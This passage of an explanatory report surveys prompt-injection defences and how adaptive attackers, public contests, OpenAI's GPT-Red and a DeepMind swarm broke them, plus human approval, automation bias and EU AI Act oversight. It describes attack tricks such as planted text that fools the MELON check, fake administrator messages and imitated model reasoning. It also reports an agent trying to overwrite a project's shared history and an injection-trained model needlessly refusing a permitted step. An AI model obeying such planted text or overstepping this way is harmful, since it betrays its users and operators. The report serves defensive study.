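People can also check a random sample of admitted items, which doesn't depend on complaints. If they check 5%, they have only a 5% chance of seeing a particular bad item, so sampling gives little protection against one dishonest job application. If a scammer runs 20 advertisements, the chance that a person checks at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Sampling works best against people who cheat in bulk, particularly if the operator removes everything a cheater has posted after finding one bad item.

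A second automatic test can cut these numbers much further. If it wrongly passes 1 in 20 of the bad items that get through the filter, only 2.5 of the original 10,000 get past both on average, and a sender with ten tries has a 0.25% chance. This requires the two tests to fail for different reasons. If both are language models given the same extracted text, they will both receive the hidden sentence, and the second may be as likely to follow it as the first.

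Adding an image of the page is more useful, because most of the tricks rely on a difference between what the file contains and what a person sees. When Keuper tested tools that extract text from papers, those that read the PDF's underlying text picked up white and tiny type, while one that read page images missed it, as a human would. Teo and colleagues gave their system both versions, and they cite the mismatch as one of two reasons it caught the planted text in those eight papers. Eight out of 50 is still a poor detection rate for a language model working unaided, and an ordinary program that compared the two versions word by word should do better.

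Neither would catch a visible instruction, which was the most common kind in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. If an applicant writes in ordinary black type that the hiring manager has already approved her, the picture and the text will match, so somebody has to check the claim, as with the emailed refund request.

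## How often injection succeeds against defended systems

An operator can defend against prompt injection by using a language model trained to prioritize instructions from some sources over others, screening the model's input, filtering its output, or restricting what the surrounding software will do on its behalf. Testers have reported success rates from under 1% to 99% for attacks on recent models, and much of the difference comes from how hard the testers tried.

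### What each defence assumes

The easiest defences to add only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks pieces of text to show where they came from, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Both are based on the assumption that a model follows planted text because the text has distracted it from its task.

Training a model on attacks, as OpenAI did to teach its instruction hierarchy, relies on future attacks resembling those in the training data. It can also make a model too cautious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to change a password without further help from the user. It needed a verification code, which it could fetch with its own tools. The original model fetched the code and changed the password, but a version trained to resist injection stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had repeatedly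 discouraged it from following text in tool results and had seldom taught it when to do so.

A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text and blocks anything it classifies as an injection. This approach relies on injections looking different from ordinary messages, which is doubtful for an injection like OpenAI's fake email about a company restructuring. False alarms also limit how strict a detector can be. If an assistant reads 10,000 messages and ten contain injections, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest messages will block about 100 of them.

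An output filter checks the model's reply before anyone receives it. The operator has to know what to block, which is easy for a password but hard for a misleading summary.

Developers who put limits outside the model assume it will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person. They use ordinary software to control which actions are allowed, such as the address check that should have protected Instagram accounts. Someone has to specify the acceptable actions in advance, and the software has to track where its information came from.

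### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies such limits to a general-purpose agent. For example, a user might ask an assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice, which arrived by email.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the plumber's latest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
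2. The software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the amount and the account number. This model has no tools.
4. The software labels both values as coming from the email.
5. Before making the payment, the software compares the labels with the operator's rules. A rule might accept an amount from an email but require the account number to come from the user's saved payees.

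If the email also contains an order to forward every invoice to a stranger, the invoices won't be forwarded, because the plan already exists and the only model that reads the order can't send anything. An attacker can still put a false account number in the email, but the rule in the last step will stop the payment. The protection depends on the rules, though, and a false amount will get through if they allow amounts taken from emails.

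Information can also leak indirectly. If a program sends a message only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who sees the message can infer that the file contains that word. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's own developers demonstrated leaks of this general type.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

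Developers often test a defence on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated agent tasks with ready-made injections. Those injections were written before the defence existed, so they weren't designed to exploit its particular weaknesses. The developer may also have trained the defence on very similar text. A low attack success rate therefore shows only that the defence stops most of those injections.

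Research on adversarial images had already run into this problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack to each defence and broke defences that had done well against existing attacks. Where a defence only hid the gradient, for instance behind a rounding step, they replaced that step with a smooth approximation and calculated the gradient from it. Two years later, according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), another team broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tested them against adaptive attacks.

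Carlini then helped to do the same to language-model defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve of them, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attackers wrote a text, ran it against the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. The team also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

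The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks on nine of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks where text came from | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% each |
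| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

A tenth defence, Data Sentinel, also failed, though the researchers measured its failure differently. Attacks on the other two defences, which mainly target jailbreaks, succeeded at least 96% of the time.

As few as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made injections succeeded against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% succeeded against MetaSecAlign. One successful attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task, so reminding the model of that task doesn't help against it.

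MELON runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the tool results, not the user's request, as the cause. Nasr and colleagues bypassed this defense with planted text that told any system writing a summary to ignore the attacker's instructions. The agent then took the attacker's action only in the run with the user's request.

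The researchers deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let them see the detectors' confidence scores. Their results show that an attacker can break these defences, but give little evidence of how hard it would be for a criminal who had neither advantage. In the scenarios that both people and the automated search faced, people as a group succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

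Dhouib and colleagues propose a different training method, which still has to pass a test of this kind. It trains a model to respond to an attacked text as the original model would respond to the clean version. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks on one open model from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the model's usefulness on legitimate tasks fell by only one point. But they tested it only against fixed attacks, which had succeeded almost as rarely against MetaSecAlign.

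### A cheaper attacker

Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker. Their automated test, AutoDojo, starts from known injections and uses a language model to diagnose why they failed and write a better one. It does this only six times for each target, and its only feedback is how often each version worked.

That was enough to weaken several defences. With the detector PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's did. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 0% to only 4.6%, so the underlying model matters too. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against PIGuard, but their attacker had more feedback and a much larger budget.

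Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. Ma and colleagues sorted the users' tasks by how much each left for outside content to decide. AutoDojo's attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out everything, such as a new address to put on file, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list. An attacker can write a to-do item as ordinary data, so a detector that looks for commands has little to flag.

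This supports OpenAI's advice to give agents explicit instructions. It also means a single average can mislead an operator whose users mostly make vague requests.

### What the public contest found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject 13 models from several companies. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed in most scenarios, an attempt had to make the agent take a harmful action and give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. For example, an agent sorting email had to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary.

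Contestants had to conceal their attacks, which made the contest harder than simply hijacking a model. In other ways it was easier than a real attack, because contestants could read the conversation that preceded the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

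Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, even though only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. If they had spread their 12,000 attempts evenly across the scenarios and each had a 0.5% chance of success, the model would have resisted every attempt in only about seven scenarios, rather than 24. Its weaknesses were therefore concentrated in some scenarios, though contestants may also have tried harder at those.

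One family of attacks presented the agent's situation as a simulation and the planted text as the simulation's control panel. It worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, text that imitated a model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models can mistake text in that style for their own. But most models in the contest had reasoning switched off, so the rate could be different with it on.

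The newest models do much better against attacks from this contest. Kurakin and colleagues cite success rates of under 1% on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest large model. But these rates come from replaying attacks that people wrote for older models, so this is another fixed test. Dziemian and colleagues assembled a collection of 2,679 attacks for replays, and only 44 of them had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Those few worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models in the contest, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models almost never worked on Opus. A model can therefore score well on the collection without being tested against many of the strongest attacks.

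### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI has tried to avoid overfitting to old attacks by training an attacker that keeps producing new ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how this model trains against other models while they learn to resist it. In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as leaking private data, and control over one part of what the defender will read. It tests texts on the defender and submits the best one. The attacker earns a reward if the injection works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many.

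GPT-Red also worked outside its training. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking messages from customers and setting prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Like the Instagram thefts, this attack relied on the system accepting a claim of identity from a source the attacker could write to.

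OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and how well the model resisted injection depended heavily on the test. None of the human-written attacks from the contest worked on it, though a judge had wrongly marked one as a success. When GPT-Red devised new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded on average. The researchers had also held back some attacks and tasks from training because they were hard or unfamiliar. GPT-5.6 resisted these more than half the time, and up to 89% of the time on some sets. Faulty labels account for some of the remaining failures.

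GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6 and then supplied most of its tests, so an attacker built by someone else might find other weaknesses. However, the tests left out the protections OpenAI puts around the model in its products. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

### The swarm

Google DeepMind ran the harshest of these tests in autumn 2026. Kurakin and colleagues used their sixteen cooperating agents to attack seven models in 100 scenarios each. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, their attacks on that same model succeeded in 34% of scenarios within 320 queries and in 13% within the first 150. Attacks succeeded in 99% of scenarios against each of three leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

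Two of the test conditions behind these figures made the attacks easier, and a third made them harder. The attacker's goals were harmless, and a model that logs a false blood pressure reading might still refuse to send out a password. The researchers also switched off the safety classifiers and other outside defences that Google normally uses with Gemini. However, they counted an attack as successful only if the model called the right tool, with almost exactly the right details, in its next turn after reading the injection.

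The researchers also ran a small test with outside defences turned on. Using GLM-5.3 as the attacker, they broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The full swarm had broken the same model in 99 of 100 scenarios. Outside defences probably explain part of that gap, but the small test also had a weaker attacker, fewer queries and openly malicious goals.

The success rate depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. Within 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon broke itself in 13% of scenarios, while other models running the same swarm broke it in about 3% at most. One reason is that Argon's agents gathered around a promising approach more quickly. A robustness score therefore depends on the attacker as well as the defender, and it can fall when a better attacker comes out, even if the defender hasn't changed.

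### What repetition does

An injection with a 1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries, so even a low rate may not reassure an operator whose agent reads thousands of messages a day. Measured success rates can rise faster or slower over repeated tries than this calculation predicts.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 rise more slowly with repeated tries. Narisetty and colleagues cite its results for an adaptive automated attacker against the model as a coding agent, which succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The actual rates are lower probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so later tries go mostly to those where many earlier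 ones failed.

The swarm's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose more quickly, from 13% after 150 queries to 34% after 320. If each query had had the same small chance of success, the rate after 320 would have been about 26%. With 100 scenarios, chance could explain some of the difference, but one would expect a faster rise from attackers that share notes and improve.

Repeated attempts are also harder for a real attacker than for a researcher, because an attacker who plants text on a web page gets feedback slowly or not at all. An attacker can avoid the wait by practising on a copy of the system, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine.

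### Nearly solved, or impossible to solve in the model

The argument that developers have nearly solved prompt injection is based on how quickly models have improved. The best attacks from hundreds of skilled people now rarely work on the newest models. The swarm broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90%, and Gemini 4 Argon in 34%. Many real attackers do little more than copy old injections from the internet, which will probably fail against a model like Gemini 4 Argon.

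Narisetty and colleagues take the opposite view, that nobody can enforce the separation of data from instructions inside the model, so something outside it has to. Like David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, they reason from the fact that the model receives everything as one stream of text. This is a good argument that training can't provide a guarantee, but training might still make successful attacks rare and difficult, and the Gemini results suggest that it can.

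Better training has greatly reduced the success of known attacks, but every strong new attacker in these studies has found others that work. An operator can't infer from a low attack success rate how the model will do against future attackers. If one successful attack could do serious harm, it makes sense to assume that the model will eventually follow an attacker's instructions and to limit the damage it can do when that happens.

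### What limits outside the model can do, and what they cost

The strongest claim for defences written in ordinary code comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. Defences that relied on the model's own behaviour lasted between 49 and 277 rounds before a reply gave away nearly everything. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, though half of those attacks also faced other defences.

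That perfect score could overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers detected leaks much as the filter did, by searching for exact matches. If the model had spelled out a password letter by letter or encoded it, both the filter and the scorer would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for a company that sells AI security testing, and their paper recommends its product.

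Their results contain a second exception, the combination of all the defences except the output filter. With that combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.1 and a single secret would have scored 0.3, so by the same measure it also kept the secrets. The safest course, which is also simpler than any of these defences, is to keep passwords out of the prompt and let a separate program use them.

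Defences that limit an AI system's actions have done well in the few adaptive tests so far. *AutoDojo* tests four of them, including CaMeL, which was the most effective defence overall. Another, Progent, checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. AutoDojo's attacks got past it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% when the model had no defence. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open model, where it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically for Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used a single hand-written attack template and a weak model, and say the result isn't conclusive. Neither team put nearly as much effort into attacking these systems as went into breaking the twelve defences in 2025.

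Defenses against injection also make agents less useful. In its developers' own tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. AutoDojo found that CaMeL caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models tested. A system called DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points. The detectors PIGuard and Protect AI cut completed tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model.

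Much of the loss is hard to avoid, because a system that fixes its plan before reading anything can't take its plan from an email. It can pay a named plumber, but it will struggle with a request to do whatever the manager's message asks. Vague requests like this also make undefended agents easiest to attack. An operator can let the agent ask the user to approve steps outside the plan, but the protection then depends on the user's judgment.

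The labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL and similar systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, including text pasted from a malicious website. None of these systems protects against output that does harm without any action. If a hidden sentence makes an AI reviewer praise a bad paper, the model has called no tool, so the software has nothing to block.

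## What a human check adds and where it fails

If an agent has to ask its user before taking a risky step, an attacker must get past the user as well as the model. A user who stops nine in ten bad proposals makes the attack ten times less likely to succeed. But in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. At that rate, an injection that would succeed 20% of the time without the check would still succeed about 17% of the time.

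### What a person can add

A person who reads a suspicious email still knows that a stranger wrote it, whereas a language model may fail to track who wrote it. She may also know things that aren't in the conversation, for example that the department head who supposedly approved a refund has been on leave all week. If she isn't sure, she can phone him. Waiting for her answer also slows the attack, and she has a reason to be careful because she may be held responsible for the decision.

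These advantages depend on her working conditions. At 20 seconds per case, she has no time for phone calls. She needs to see the original email as well as the agent's account of it, because an attacker may be able to influence what she sees. She must also be free to refuse. If her manager judges her by the number of cases she clears, she will probably learn to approve them, and holding her accountable will then do little except determine who gets blamed.

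Even with enough time and authority, she may stop paying attention if nearly every request is harmless.

### The habit of saying yes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports or recommends. Psychologists studied it in aviation long before AI agents existed. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These people missed events that the computer failed to point out, and they did worse at monitoring than people who had no computer. They also followed its bad recommendations when their training and other, accurate instruments contradicted it.

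Users of AI agents show a similar habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%.

People may approve nearly every request even if they read each one carefully. If 99 requests in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but this rate isn't directly comparable with the approval rate for requests, because a plan can be poor without being dangerous.

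According to the company's data on users' settings, nearly half of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

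The experiment measured attention more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

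Anthropic also tested an automated classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of those 937. They blocked only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier tended to get past people too. This is evidence against the idea that people and models fail differently. But these testers mostly didn't read carefully, and a person who does may well notice different things from a model.

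The 13.6% probably understates what engineers would catch in their own projects, where they have more to lose than the testers did in a test environment. On the other hand, a real attacker would try to make the dangerous command look safe, and nobody did that in the test. Anthropic also had an interest in people doing badly, because it published the result to justify replacing permission requests with its own automated check, which became the default for some customers that month.

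Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen which check to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

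None of these figures measures how well people stop prompt injection. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested the automated check against injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. But even without the check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the check had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, and the test didn't include human approval.

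### Support staff get fooled too

A company that takes its chatbot off account recovery usually has to use people instead, and criminals already know how to deceive them. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a phone company's employee to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, then receives the victim's login codes. In help-desk fraud, the caller poses as a locked-out colleague who needs a new password. Threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security, in an interview about the Instagram takeovers, that human support employees fall for this kind of manipulation and that AI bots are equally eager to help.

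Goldin was comparing the kind of weakness a clerk and a chatbot have, not how often each fails. Even if both were equally easy to fool, the chatbot would usually lose more accounts because an attacker can try it many more times.

A chatbot needs to be harder to fool than a person, because an attacker can try it many more times. Suppose, using invented rates, that a criminal spends ten minutes on each call to a help desk and 5% of the calls work. In eight hours he can make 48 calls and get two or three accounts. A program that holds 100 two-minute chats at once can make 24,000 attempts in the same time, and if only one in a thousand works, it gets 24 accounts. To lose no more accounts than the help desk, the chatbot would have to be 500 times harder to fool, though a limit on attempts would reduce the difference.

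A clerk who realises she has been tricked can warn her colleagues, while copies of a chatbot will keep making the same mistake until the operator notices it. But human staff can share flaws too. If a company's procedure is to accept a date of birth as proof of identity, every employee who follows it will accept a stolen one. Some phone-company employees have also taken bribes to carry out SIM swaps, which is not a risk with a chatbot.

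Replacing the chatbot with people would therefore slow attackers down but would not remove the weakness. Clerks need a working address check behind them as much as a chatbot does.

### Checking 10,000 actions a day

Suppose an operator's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking every action would take about 56 hours, which is a full working day for seven people. Checking only the 200 riskiest would take about 1.1 hours.

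Another model will usually choose those 200. Anthropic published error rates for an early version of its automated check, which show what such a filter can miss. In that check, a fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower model then reconsiders what the filter flagged. The slower model can block an action without asking anyone, but an operator who sends flagged actions to a person instead can use the same rates to estimate the work involved.

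| What the person checks | Harmless actions to check, out of 10,000 | Time at 20 seconds each | Dangerous actions the person never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 56 hours | None |
| Whatever the fast filter flags | 850 | 4.7 hours | 6.6% |
| Whatever both stages flag | 40 | 13 minutes | 17% |

The shorter lists save a great deal of work, but the person can't stop dangerous actions that aren't on them. The percentages in the last column are rough because they come from only 52 real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions without an attacker involved. An attacker who studied the filter could probably get more dangerous actions past it.

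A reviewer may stop more attacks by checking fewer actions. If 10 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer who checks everything will see one dangerous action per thousand. If she checks only the 48 actions that both stages flag, about eight of them, or one in six, will be dangerous, and she is much more likely to stay alert. Both stages flag 83% of the dangerous actions, so if she stops 90% of those, she stops 75% of the total (0.83 × 0.9). A tired reviewer who checks everything may catch only 5%, as the testers did late in their sessions.

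But the filter may fail to send people the cases where they could help most. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. The user could have said whether she meant that, but the filter let the action through without her review.

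Ranking actions one at a time can also miss harm that adds up. A single $5,000 refund will probably make the list, while 500 refunds of $20 may not, though they cost twice as much. To address this, the operator can keep running totals and add some randomly chosen actions to the list. The random sample also gives an estimate of what the filter misses.

An operator can also test its reviewers. Airports insert pictures of weapons into some X-ray scans to keep security staff attentive and to measure how many they notice. Harmless test cases would do the same for people who approve an agent's actions, and would replace the assumed 90% with a measured figure.

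What helps a person check an agent's actions doesn't always help an automated check. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The company removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the documents so that injected text couldn't reach it. Without them, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to delete. A person can trace the detail to an email, but she then has to read it, and it may persuade her too.

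### A refund can wait but a car can't

A shop can hold a refund overnight until somebody has looked at it, and the customer will at worst be annoyed. The delay helps even if nobody at the shop looks closely. When someone asks to change an account's email address, the operator can send a warning to the old address and wait a day before making the change, which gives the real owner, who knows best whether the request is genuine, a chance to object.

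A car approaching a junction can't wait for human approval. At 30 miles per hour it covers about 13 metres per second, so if its camera can read a sign from 30 metres away, the car reaches the sign in a little over two seconds. During a 20-second check it would travel nearly 270 metres. Only a driver already watching the road can step in, and a driverless car doesn't have one.

Actions that can't wait therefore need safeguards that work without a person. For the rest, the operator has to decide how much delay customers will accept. It makes sense to save human attention for actions that are hard to undo. If a shop can reclaim a refund, reviewing it the next morning is enough. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite its testers' poor results.

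### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias.

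The article doesn't cap the number of cases per hour or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on the provider and neglects other causes of automation bias, including the setting in which people use the system. The figures from Claude Code support their argument. The organisation that uses the system largely determines how many requests a reviewer sees in a day, and a warning from the provider doesn't make the fiftieth request easier to read.

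Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, favours the scholar Green's proposal for a move towards institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review, instead of relying on an individual to catch errors. This wouldn't stop a particular attack, but it might stop an agency from adopting a system whose reviewers can't do their job.

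Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Two people who each independently catch 90% of false matches will together catch 99%, but if each catches only 13.6%, they will together catch about 25%.

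The next article covers attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a job application seems to fit that description. It also requires resilience to ordinary errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise separates deliberate attacks from natural changes in the data, both of which can cause wrong outputs.

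Many of the systems that strangers have attacked fall outside both articles. The European Commission's published examples of high-risk systems include tools that evaluate job applicants and software that assesses people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for unemployment benefits, even if the benefits software only makes a recommendation to an official. But a chatbot that helps customers fill in a credit application isn't high-risk if it plays no part in the assessment. A shop's sales bot is unlikely to be high-risk either.

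One of the Commission's exceptions relies on a human check, although the Act recognises that such checks have weaknesses. Software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits is not high-risk, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. If the official reads only the summary, an error in it could decide the case, yet neither article would apply to the software.

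Cars are subject to separate rules. *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that cars must pass type approval, a check against safety and environmental standards, before they go on sale. Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act don't apply to carmakers directly, but the EU must take the articles' requirements "into account" when it writes type-approval rules for AI safety components, according to the European Commission's *Article 109* page. A car's protection against stickers will therefore depend on those rules.

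The two articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them less than a month beforehand. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that the Act covers directly.

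Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, private employers can keep using it even if it meets neither article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

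## Which deployments stand to lose most

Few operators can have a person check everything their AI systems do, so they need to know where a successful attack would do the most damage. The sophistication of an attack is a poor guide to the damage it can do. A visitor typed a few plain sentences to get a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Tahoe for a dollar, and the dealer kept the car. Thieves also typed a few plain sentences to Instagram's support assistant and got into as many as 20,225 accounts.

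### A simple model of loss

The expected loss from attacks on a system is roughly

expected loss = attempts × success rate × share not stopped × loss per success

Here the success rate is the share of attempts that make the system choose the attacker's action. The share not stopped is the fraction of those actions that get past any reviewer or separate program and take effect.

In a hypothetical example, strangers make 10,000 attempts to manipulate a chatbot in a year and 0.5% of them work, which gives 50 successes. If the bot only gives information, each success might cost the operator $5 in staff time, or $250 in total. If it helps people recover their accounts, each might cost $500, or $25,000 in total. Human reviewers who stopped 90% of the fraudulent account resets would cut that loss to $2,500. If they stopped only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's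 experiment, the loss would still be $21,600.

At $30 an hour and 20 seconds per request, paying reviewers to check the 10,000 attempts would cost about $1,700. That is much less than the $22,500 good reviewers save for the account-recovery bot, but more than the $225 they save for the information bot. Because nobody can pick out the attempts beforehand, reviewers would have to check the honest requests too. If there are 99 of those for every attempt, checking them all costs about $167,000, far more than it saves for either bot. A program that compares an email address with the one on file costs almost nothing per request, so an operator should get that working first and have staff review only the cases the program can't decide.

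### What sets the numbers

The number of attempted attacks depends on who can supply input and how many times they can try without penalty. Anyone can open a chat with a shop's bot and start again after a refusal. An assistant that reads only documents written by a firm's own staff has few possible attackers, but if it also reads incoming email, anyone with an email account could attack it.

The loss from a successful attack depends most on what the system is allowed to do. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a survey for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani rates a browser assistant that can only summarize pages as low-risk and one that can send email, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. Operators often grant more power than a task needs because giving an agent its user's login is easiest. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI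 warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorized.

It also matters whose property is at risk. A shop pays for the discounts its bot gives away, and it can fix the bot. But when a support assistant gives away an account, most of the loss falls on the account's owner, who had no say in how the assistant worked. If customers bear nine-tenths of the $25,000 loss in the example, the operator loses only $2,500 and will spend too little on protection unless a court, a regulator or concern for its reputation gives it a reason to spend more.

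Some losses are smaller if the operator can undo the action, for instance by restoring deleted files from a backup that the agent couldn't delete.

Losses grow the longer an attack goes unstopped. The Instagram takeovers averaged about 460 accounts a day, or roughly 3,200 for each extra week. Text planted on web pages can last much longer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a study of instructions to AI systems on the public web, found that 65.8% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier had already contained an injection then.

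### When one method spreads

The example assumed that each attempt had a small, independent chance of success. If that chance were 0.5% and there were 10,000 attempts a year, between 36 and 64 would succeed in about 19 years out of 20, and the operator could budget for the losses as shops do for shoplifting.

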